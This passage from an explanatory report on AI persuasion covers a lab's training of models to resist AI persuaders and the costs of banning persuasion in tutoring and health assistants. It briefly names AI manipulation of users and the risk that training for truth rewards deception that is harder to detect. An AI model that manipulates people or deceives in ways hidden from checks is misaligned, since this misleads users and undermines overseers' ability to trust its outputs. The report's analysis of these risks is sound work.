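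The Shanghai AI Laboratory took the opposite approach in the 2026 update, F1.5, of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). It trained the target to resist, using 9,566 records of human behaviour and then practice against a persuader. The laboratory reports that the average shift in opinion fell by 49% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by 62% for one with 7 billion. (The individual results for the smaller model imply a fall of about 60%.)

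Both sides of these conversations were AI systems, so the result provides little evidence about protecting people, who can't be retrained this way. The training could still help an AI agent that approves payments or negotiates with other agents. But it rewarded models for keeping their position on subjects where they held strong views, so it might also teach them to ignore good arguments. The laboratory found no loss of performance on programming and science tests, but those tests wouldn't reveal this problem.

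### What a ban on persuasion would cost

A developer who couldn't separate manipulation from honest persuasion might restrict both, including persuasion that people want. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people willingly seek persuasion from services for educational coaching, weight management and learning new skills. A tutor, for example, has to convince a pupil that a wrong method is wrong. A patient with high blood pressure who feels well may stop taking their tablets, and a health assistant that explained why stopping was a bad idea would be more useful than one that could only list the options neutrally.

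Restricting biology capabilities has drawbacks too, but a company can give virologists access and withhold it from everyone else. The benefits of persuasion go to ordinary users, so reserving it for specialists would lose most of those benefits. A ban on persuasion would also rule out the warden, which protects people by changing what they believe about a chatbot.

Limiting persuasion would also rule out the conversations that weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Requiring accurate arguments might not, since Costello and colleagues found that this made a model much worse at promoting such theories but about as good at countering them. Limiting falsehoods therefore looks more promising than limiting persuasion, but Bengio and colleagues warn that developers would have to decide what counts as true, and that training for truth can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect.
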